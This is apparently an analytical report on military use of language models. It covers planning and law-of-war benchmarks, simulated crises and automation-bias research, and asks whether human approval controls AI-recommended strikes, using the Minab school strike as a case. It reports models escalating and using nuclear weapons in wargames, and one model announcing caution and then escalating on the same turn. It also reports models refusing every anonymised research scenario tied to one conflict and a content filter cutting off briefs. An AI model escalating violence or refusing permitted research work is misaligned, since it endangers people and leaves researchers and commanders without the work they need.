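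About 60% of the missed points were absent from the briefs. To find these, an officer must either read the documents or work from a separate list of questions. The second method looks promising because lack of space was part of the problem. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the 3,000-word limit on briefs, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Raising a model's reasoning effort from low to high changed its score by at most 0.08, and sometimes lowered it.

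Nobody knows what people would score, so the 62% can't be called a failing grade. A human team needs a week or more to write such a brief, and the study includes no human-written briefs. Four qualified planners graded a sample of the models' work, and their grades agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another model, GPT-5.6, did the main grading, and its grades matched those of individual planners about as well as the planners' grades matched each other.

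Its count of serious mistakes is less reliable. It found three to five of the listed mistakes in an average brief, about two of them critical. In the sample that the planners also graded, it marked 45% of the critical mistakes as present, while a majority of the planners marked only 9%. Confusing wording may explain some of the gap, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected 13 items. The evidence that models leave things out is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make dangerous errors.

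A model can also stop working. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief in one crisis and four of five in another, mid-sentence and without explanation. A supplier might remove such a filter for a military customer, but a command would need to know before a crisis whether it had been removed.

### Legal limits in tactical plans

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tactical decisions in 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, and measured how often their recommendations complied with applicable legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Across all nine models, 38% of violations involved disproportionate force and 27% involved attacks on protected sites.

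Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints broke fewer of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models violate rules mainly because they fail to recognise that the rules apply. This fits the omissions in MA-Bench, and is a reason to ask a model directly whether a site has protected status rather than rely on a general plan to mention it. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) also found critical gaps in a separate test of 21 commercial models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics.

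Li and colleagues also ran three much smaller models on a gaming laptop, and these complied only 31 to 38.5% of the time. Compressing them to save memory made them worse, and one fell to 7.5%. A headquarters that has lost its network link might have to use a local model, so its tests should cover that model too. Larger models did worse in difficult settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for decision quality in open country but 0.80 in cities, where there are more civilians and protected buildings. Li and colleagues also report that performance fell severely when they removed parts of the intelligence.

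The compliance figures may be too high for the leading models. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were two of the three judges, although they had to follow checklists written by military lawyers. The commercial models also refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, even though Li and colleagues had replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A". The models probably recognised the events, and if so, they may also have drawn on published judgements about what was lawful. Li and colleagues screened for memorised scenarios, but the more rigorous of their two methods works only on open models.

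### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put models in charge of fictional governments. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the same model controlled all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Action scores ran from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

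All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. These differences suggest that a model's training greatly affects how much it escalates.

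*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which Rivera and colleagues did not do. In its wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same choices. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

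All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon choose targets. The simulated discussions contained surprisingly little disagreement, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Staff who ask a model to argue both sides of a plan may therefore get less disagreement than they want, at least from models of that generation.

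In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

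At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a feature that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a time limit. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The number of games is also small.

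### From a game to a headquarters

These games are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend escalation in a real headquarters. Payne's players won by gaining territory or knocking out an opponent, and the other side exploited restraint. No humans played the same game, so nobody knows whether people would have done better under those rules. A staff would also normally ask a model for options within a commander's guidance, not to act as head of government. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions could have made their agents more or less likely to escalate.

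The sensitivity to framing is more likely to carry over to a headquarters, because staff there also give a model goals, priorities and deadlines. Lamparth and colleagues found that adding the president's priorities made GPT-3.5 more willing to fire on Chinese vessels, even though the third priority, after protecting American lives and limiting damage to the ships, was to avoid escalation. A model that gives most weight to the first priority may be following its instructions well, but the officer who wrote the list may not have meant it to favor opening fire.

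A command's staff could test a model by giving it the same intelligence with and without a deadline, or with the priorities in a different order, and checking whether its advice changes. Some changes would be sensible, since a three-day plan is useless to a commander who has only one day. But the commander should know if adding a deadline makes the model favour a strike even when there is enough time for every option.

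Payne's finding about concessions suggests that human staff should also check that the options include waiting, withdrawing and negotiating whenever these are realistic. A list without them can push a commander towards force even if the options are unranked.

### Why a model with the right records can still be wrong

Suppose an analyst asks the system who guards a suspected missile warehouse. Its search of the records typically returns only the few passages closest to the question in wording or meaning. If none mentions guards, the best answer is that the records don't contain this information. But reports about warehouses often name a guard force, so the model may name a plausible unit unless its training and instructions make "unknown" the more likely answer.

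Giving the model the right passages makes a supported answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The model can still combine reports about two different warehouses, or turn "possibly a launcher" into "a launcher". It can also draw a conclusion from five reports that none of them supports. Requiring a source for each sentence catches some of these errors, as the table shows.

| Fault | Does checking the cited source expose it? | What else would help |
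|---|---|---|
| The model invents a report | Yes; ordinary software can find that the report doesn't exist | Blocking answers that cite missing records |
| A real report doesn't support the claim | Yes, if someone reads the passage | A second model that compares claim and passage |
| The summary drops a word of doubt | Yes, if the reader is careful | Carrying confidence labels over from the source |
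| The search misses an important report | No | A separate search, or a sample of unused reports |
| The report is out of date | Only if the reader notices its date | Fresh imagery and a date of last confirmation |

A summary that accurately repeats an outdated record, like those reportedly behind the Minab strike, contains no hallucination, so a better language model would not correct it. The summary can even make the record's age harder to notice by dropping the date at the top of the original form and using the present tense, as in "the building is a barracks." Software could show the date beside each claim and use the present tense only for claims that someone has recently confirmed.

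Published planning tests do not give a usable hallucination rate. In MA-Bench, an automatic classification of the missed points attributed only 1.6% to incorrect or unsupported content, but left 28% unclassified. The grading model also had no access to the original documents, so it could catch mistakes that the planners had anticipated, but not an invented bridge or battalion that no grading item mentioned. To measure hallucination, graders would have to compare every factual claim in a brief with the documents.

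### Confidence and wording

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, matters as much for a language model as for a statistical one. A commander can work with a tool that often reports low confidence, as long as the claims it marks as uncertain are the ones more likely to be wrong. But if only 150 of 200 claims marked "90% certain" are true, the label will lead officers to check those claims too little.

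MA-Bench tested whether models preserved doubt already in the documents, though it did not require them to give probabilities. Some items penalised a brief for treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Models fell for about 35% of the traps that a single document had stated plainly, a group that includes this kind. These counts come from the less reliable part of the grading.

In Payne's games, the models had to give forecasts with confidence levels. In open-ended games, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts missed the opponent's move by an average of 85 points on an escalation ladder that reached 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. These averages don't show that forecasts sometimes failed at decisive moments. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the next-to-last turn and predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and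 won. A forecaster can seem accurate while an enemy behaves consistently, then fail when the enemy changes course.

Stating a doubt did not necessarily make a model more cautious. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be underestimating the risk of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn. A commander who reads "moderate confidence" on a plan therefore shouldn't assume that the plan allows for the uncertainty.

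Consistency differs from accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Lamparth and colleagues found that, given the same crisis, models answered more or less aggressively depending on whether they first wrote out a discussion among the players or named the players' actions directly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected at least three briefs per crisis from each model but averaged the scores, which is a good way to rank models but hides how much the briefs vary. They have released every brief, so others can measure that variation.

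A targeting staff could test a ranking by asking the same question in ten equivalent ways and shuffling the order of the reports. If the top target changes in three of the ten, its position depends heavily on the wording or the report order. Staff could still use the list as candidates to investigate, but they would have no reason to rely on the ranking.

### How current the tests are

| Test | Models | Compared with the leading models of December 2026 |
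|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and its base version, Claude 2, Llama 2 | Several generations older |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Several generations older |
| Nellis sprints, 2025 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | At least one generation older; two were smaller models in their families |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six open models | About one generation older |
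| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3 and 16 others | Close; GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have since appeared |

The scores from 2024 are almost useless for estimating how often a current model would escalate. On MA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's weighted score was 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4's, which gives some idea of the pace of improvement. The newest models may well do better than 62%. But every model tested showed the pattern of missing inferences, and neither a larger model nor more reasoning removed it.

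Military users may not have the newest model. Ohlund said it can take months to certify new software for classified networks, despite Hegseth's order to field commercial models within 30 days of release. A command therefore needs test results for the version on its own network, using its own records and the questions its staff ask.

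## Whether human approval amounts to control

Testing a model on its own can't show how safe it is in a headquarters, where an officer can reject its proposals. Most positions on military AI rely on that officer to stop bad strikes, but Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that human control can't be reduced to "who clicks last".

Approval gives an officer control only to the extent that it depends on whether the strike is sound. An officer who approves 98% of both sound and unsound nominations has full authority to refuse but barely changes what gets bombed, while one who approves 95% of the sound nominations and 20% of the unsound ones blocks most of the unsound strikes. Judging a review process therefore requires knowing both approval rates, and official accounts of Maven and Agent Network include neither.

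### Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments on automation bias. The researchers put 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics*, 2000). Half had only the instruments, while the other half also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The instruments were always right, and the computer was usually right.

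Students using the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the instruments contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. A targeting officer would make an omission error by not looking for a clinic because the software raised no warning, and a commission error by approving a nomination that the imagery on the next screen contradicts.

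A related report, *Automation*, compared people with and without an aid on identical events and found that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain was three percentage points on events the aid announced, against the loss of 38 points on those it missed. The aid would then increase the total number of correct responses as long as it missed fewer than about 7% of events. But that total would be a poor measure for targeting if the missed events were the ones involving civilians.

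Professional pilots also made both kinds of error, which suggests that the students were not simply careless. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the exercise with pilots of modern airliners, whose cockpits display most information on computer screens. When the pilots received a false warning of an engine fire, they shut the engine down although other indicators showed it running normally, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. This matters for investigations because an officer who honestly reports having checked the evidence may be wrong.

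Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question using a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment, so they did not show that a person's reliance on AI changes in this way as they learn about it. If it does, a one-day introduction to Maven could lead a sceptical officer to rely on it too much.

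The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54, presumably because people could not tell which advice to reject.

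Those results cast doubt on the assumption that a person and a machine are safer together. They don't show whether that assumption fails for strikes, because most of the experiments counted all errors equally. An officer who rejects ten good nominations to stop one attack on a hospital lowers the accuracy score but may still be worth having.

Few published experiments have tested how military analysts work with a language model. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports one, which used a demonstration system built with the German company Aleph Alpha. The system searched and summarised texts and picked out names. Under time pressure, participants who had the tools produced clearly better assessments than a control group, though they were no more confident in them. The tools were less useful for ambiguous and contradictory information.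 This is good evidence for using language models to get through reading, but the experiment measured added value and did not test whether analysts notice bad advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in AI, were given six written cases. Half could consult ordinary advice from ChatGPT. The other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85%. The second scored 73%, even though its doctors were qualified to spot the errors and free to ignore the advice.

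| Study | Who took part | Source of advice | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | Monitoring computer | A simulated flight |
| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots | Cockpit automation | A simulated flight |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults from the general public | AI system or human analyst | Nothing outside the survey |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Participants in 106 experiments | Many kinds of AI | Usually little or nothing |
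| Nitzl and colleagues | People doing an intelligence analysis exercise | Language-model tools | The quality of an exercise |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Language model | Written cases, with no patients |

No lives and few careers depended on the decisions in these experiments. Real stakes might make people more careful, or they might make them more deferential. Just before an election, for example, some American judges were more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain defendants. The experiments show that competent people often fail to use the right evidence even when they have it, but we can't infer from them how often a tired major in a headquarters under attack would do the same.

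### Patriot and Aegis

US military crews have supervised automatic weapons for decades. Crews of the Army's Patriot and the Navy's shipborne Aegis learned to trust the automation in different ways.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The crew could have refused to fire, but they had about a minute to decide. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The procedure suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never mounted. The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. At that ratio, software that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would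 produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so the crews should have been far more suspicious of alarms than they had learned to be.

The F/A-18's destruction shows how a person can authorise a shot without meaning to. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were.

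John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the Army Research Laboratory, spent years working on the Patriot's problems. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that supervising an automatic system demands more expertise than operating a manual one. The supervisor has little to do until something unusual happens, and then has to understand it at once. Yet the Army had tended to give the job to junior soldiers drilled in routine procedures.

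Scharre found a different culture on Aegis ships. Captains decide in advance which threats the system may engage by itself and under what conditions, and crews enter those rules as "doctrine". Crews train at length on how the rules work and change them to suit the mission. In Scharre's account, the automation carries out a decision the captain has already thought through. This supports tighter permissions and better training, although a comparison of two services facing different threats can't separate the effect of culture from that of circumstances.

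In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Navy investigators found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The captain, who was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, approved the shot, so a rule requiring human approval for every shot would not have saved the passengers.

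### Ten reviewers and a thousand recommendations

In an invented example, a command has ten reviewers on duty round the clock and receives 1,000 strike recommendations in 24 hours. The reviewers have 14,400 minutes of working time in total, or 14.4 minutes for each recommendation. If 50 of the recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of those let 10 through, and reviewers who catch 20% let 40 through.

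Suppose 950 of 1,000 strike recommendations are sound, and careful and careless reviewers both approve all of them. If the careful reviewers also approve 10 wrongful strikes and the careless ones approve 40, their approval rates are 96% and 99%. An inspector who saw only those rates could easily miss that the careless reviewers approved four times as many wrongful strikes.

Careful review also blocks some sound recommendations. Suppose the reviewers who catch 80% of the 50 wrong recommendations also reject one in ten of the 950 sound ones. They would reject 135 in all, 40 wrong and 95 sound. A commander who looked into a handful of those refusals would find that most had blocked a legitimate target, and might press the reviewers to relax. Yet rejecting the 40 wrong recommendations may have saved many lives, while the other 95 refusals each caused a delay or a missed opportunity.

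The 14.4-minute figure is generous because it assumes no breaks or handovers. Keeping ten people at their desks 24 hours a day takes 30 people on eight-hour shifts. Recommendations also come in surges. If half of them arrive within six hours, the average for that period falls to 7.2 minutes. Both figures are still far longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on some targets in Gaza.

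The length of a review matters less than what the reviewer can do in that time. Fourteen minutes is long enough to read a target folder, open the cited reports and compare dates. A reviewer who needs a new photograph, or an answer from an analyst who is unavailable, must be able to defer the decision without penalty. Otherwise the reviewer has to either approve the target based on the folder alone or reject a target that may be sound.

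### When the reviewer reads the same record

Extra time does not help reviewers catch an error they have no way to see. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations rest on an outdated building record, and that the reviewers check each recommendation against that same record. Those 30 will match the record and pass. If the reviewers catch 80% of the other 20 errors, they stop 16 and let 34 through. Their real catch rate is 32%, although they are as diligent as before and would catch 80% in an exercise that used only other kinds of error.

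A second reviewer doesn't help either if both open the same file. The command still has only one piece of evidence, even though their agreement looks like two confirmations. Language models make this easier to overlook because they can use one record to produce a summary, a map label and a written justification, each in different words. An officer who reads all three may think the case is well supported.

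The United States made this kind of mistake without a language model in May 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the House intelligence committee that July that the agency had nominated the building because it believed it was a Yugoslav military supply headquarters. Staff checked the location against several databases of places to avoid and found no conflict, because all of them still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer, who knew about the site separately, questioned the target, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. On Tenet's account, the only useful doubt came from someone whose information did not come from those databases.

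Outdated records reportedly led to the school strike in Minab. Even with an hour to review each target, officers could still have approved the strike unless someone looked at the building itself.

### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the bipartisan Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission examined whether human approval ensures control at its House of Representatives hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Oliverio, the witnesses who doubted that it does argued that AI now does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so it also applies to software like Maven.

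One of the five listed witnesses came from Human Rights Watch, which had proposed a standard in June. It would require states to keep the speed and scale of military systems "within the cognitive capacities of users" and to ensure that humans make life-and-death decisions in practice, not only on paper. Another witness came from the American branch of Amnesty International. A joint statement that Amnesty International (2026) published, also in June, says the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks create new risks to accountability.

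Human Rights Watch's standard is sensible, but a command can't apply it without knowing what those capacities are, and they depend on the task. A reviewer can compare two dates in seconds but may need a day to work out who lives in an apartment block. The Pentagon and suppliers are the most likely to have figures on how long reviewers take and how often they refuse, but none of the listed witnesses represented either.

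Lack of time also only partly explains why human approval can fall short of control. Skitka's students and Mosier's pilots made errors with correct instruments in front of them, and the staff who approved the Belgrade target had days to do so. Just Security gives more weight to the effects on operators, who, besides showing automation bias, may lose practice and become less able to form their own views.

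Some evidence from medicine suggests that experienced professionals can lose skill after they start working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But if targeting staff lose skill in the same way, human review will get worse as the software spreads, and good results in the first year will be weak evidence of how well staff review its recommendations in the fifth.

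### Changes to headquarters procedure

An officer could read the reports on a site and write down "strike", "don't strike" or "can't tell" before seeing the software's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this method and two similar ones with 199 online participants. Taken together, the three methods reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did, although participants disliked the designs that worked best.

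In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded their own judgment before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first seems to make people more stubborn as well as more independent. This is mostly a good trade when the AI recommends a strike, because a wrongful strike is worse than a missed one, but a bad one when the AI warns that civilians are present, because an officer who has already written "strike" will be more inclined to dismiss the warning. A command should therefore show warnings from the start and withhold only the recommendation to attack until the officer has recorded a judgment.

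This takes time, so reviewers in the invented example could do it for a random 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, spending 45 minutes on each. That would take 4,500 minutes and leave 11 minutes for each of the other 900. The sample would also show how often officers who haven't seen the advice reach the same conclusion as the software.

Independent sources are arguably the best way to catch errors from a shared faulty record. In July a bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill on military AI (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). For five years, it would require a commander or operator to use a secondary source to verify any target of a system it covers (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, 2026). If fresh imagery exposed half of the 30 errors caused by old records in the invented example, the reviewers would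 stop 31 of the 50 wrong recommendations instead of 16.

How much the rule achieves depends on what counts as secondary. Two databases that copy from each other are effectively one source, as happened in Belgrade. People may also ignore a good source, as the students in the simulator often did with their perfect instruments. A stronger procedure would have a second analyst describe the building from new imagery, without knowing that anyone had nominated it as a target, and would hold the strike until that description arrived. The imagery might reveal a playground, but it still wouldn't show that families were sheltering in a basement.

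Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, and they may improve it. People who search for rare things tend to miss them. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Accurate targeting software creates the same problem, because the rarer its errors become, the less a reviewer expects to find one. Planting false nominations makes errors more common and keeps reviewers looking. For the same reason, a test with many planted errors will overstate the catch rate in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

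A test also needs enough planted errors to give a precise result. If reviewers catch 8 of 10, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Catching 40 of 50 narrows the range to roughly 67 to 89%. The planted errors should include outdated records and missing reports as well as obvious blunders, or the test will measure only how well reviewers catch easy errors. On a live system, the software would need to withdraw each planted error automatically after the decision, whatever the reviewer chose. Exercises are the better place to start because they avoid the risk of a planted error affecting a real operation.

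A workload cap would limit how many recommendations each reviewer may receive. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that volunteers noticed failures of an automatic system well when watching it was their only task, but much worse when they also had to steer and manage fuel. That supports giving reviewers no other tasks, but it doesn't establish how many targets an hour are too many. A command could find that limit by planting errors, varying the pace of review, and measuring when reviewers start to catch fewer of them. If a sound review took 45 minutes, ten reviewers on duty around the clock could handle 320 recommendations a day, and a command that wanted 1,000 would need 32.

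Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive it, and defences that must react at once would be exempt. Five seconds may be enough to recognise a mistake on a video feed, but it isn't enough to open a target folder in a headquarters, and software designers could plan for only that much time. A cap on the number of cases each reviewer handles is harder to evade than a minimum time, because a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

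Showing users an aid's confidence has helped in at least one demanding setting. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a simulated flight in icing conditions with an aid that diagnosed where the ice was forming. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were quicker to abandon an action that wasn't working. Across the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, however, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. One possible reason is that a confidence score helps only when it is higher for good advice than for bad. The published planning tests don't show that language models' confidence meets this condition for military reports.

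Another common proposal is to assign responsibility by name. The House bill would have the Pentagon identify each commander or operator who authorises, supervises or ends such a use of force. Mosier and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. Naming someone may be necessary for justice after a bad strike, but this experiment offers little evidence that it would help prevent one.

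Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues (2000) ran another flight-simulator study, *Automation Bias and Errors*, to test whether crews do better than individuals. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, which is discouraging for any procedure that relies on a second signature. Teaching participants about automation bias made them better at resisting wrong instructions, which reduced commission errors, but it did not reduce omission errors. This limited benefit is consistent with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which doctors who had studied AI still scored worse with faulty advice.

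A targeting course could teach officers to check the software's output, with practice on cases where it is wrong. It would be unwise to expect the same course to make them notice what the output leaves out. To catch those omissions, a headquarters would need an analyst who searches the reports on a site for schools, clinics and families before the target nomination appears, and the strike would have to wait until someone had read the analyst's findings.

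## What the Iran war and earlier campaigns show

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. UN investigators and a preliminary US inquiry both attribute the strike to American forces. An American analyst had examined the site closely and noted in 2019 that it had changed, but the note never reached the commanders who approved targets. The strike is the clearest public example of a bad record passing through a targeting process built around Maven, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

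### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images examined by Human Rights Watch (2026) show that a wall went up between February and September 2016, separating the school from the rest of the compound. The school also gained its own entrance, which had no security post. Videos filmed just after the strike show a football pitch, a volleyball net and brightly painted walls.

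Three years after the wall appeared, the analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool had no link to the military's official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

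The New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown a walled-off building with its own gate, so the age of the imagery can't fully explain why successive reviewers did not change the entry. The reviewers may have checked that a building still stood at the coordinates without rechecking what it was used for.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passed the site to Central Command with a code that labelled the school a military target, according to The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Middle East Eye, also citing the Times, reports that Central Command officers used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

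People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. "Recommended" could mean that an algorithm picked the site from a database, or that the software displayed a target people had already listed. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on Central Command's list since before the war, which makes the second reading plausible.

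The software may also have raised a warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that staff had put "expediency" ahead of repeated warnings to re-verify it (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

Intelligence agencies could still have vetted the target, a step that American doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Reviewers could also have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but Albergotti could not establish whether they did. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions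 about the team's role.

The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. during the school week. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first hit downstairs, and by the time the second hit the floor above, children had moved up there.

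Early reports of the death toll were mostly higher than later ones. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead and Lawfare at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. In October, Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian harm, reported at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. EconoTimes attributes a count of 157, including 123 children, to the UN mission. According to the Associated Press, Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but according to The New Arab, they reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers. One of those outlets may have confused the total with the number of children.

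### Four accounts of the cause

| Account | Evidence behind it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school |
| Bloomberg, September | People involved in the internal review | An outdated record, too much confidence in Maven, and no check by civilian-harm specialists |
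| UN mission, September | Interviews, satellite images, videos and munitions analysis; no reply from Washington | US forces aimed at the school without verifying enough |
| Pentagon inquiry | Access to planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike | Unpublished, apart from leaks of a preliminary finding of US fault |

The first two accounts disagree less than their headlines suggest. In both, people first failed to correct a record. Bloomberg's sources add that the software turned that record into a recommendation that some Central Command staff trusted too much. Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, while Bloomberg's sources could draw on months of investigation.

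Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for building such a check. But if Bloomberg is right, Central Command's software recommended the site anyway.

Bloomberg's sources blame overconfidence and CNN's blame haste, and the two problems call for different remedies. If officers trusted Maven despite an alert about old intelligence, that was automation bias, which training might reduce. If they understood the alert but went ahead to save time, even an accurate advisory warning would not stop them, and the remedy would be a rule that holds the strike until someone checks the site.

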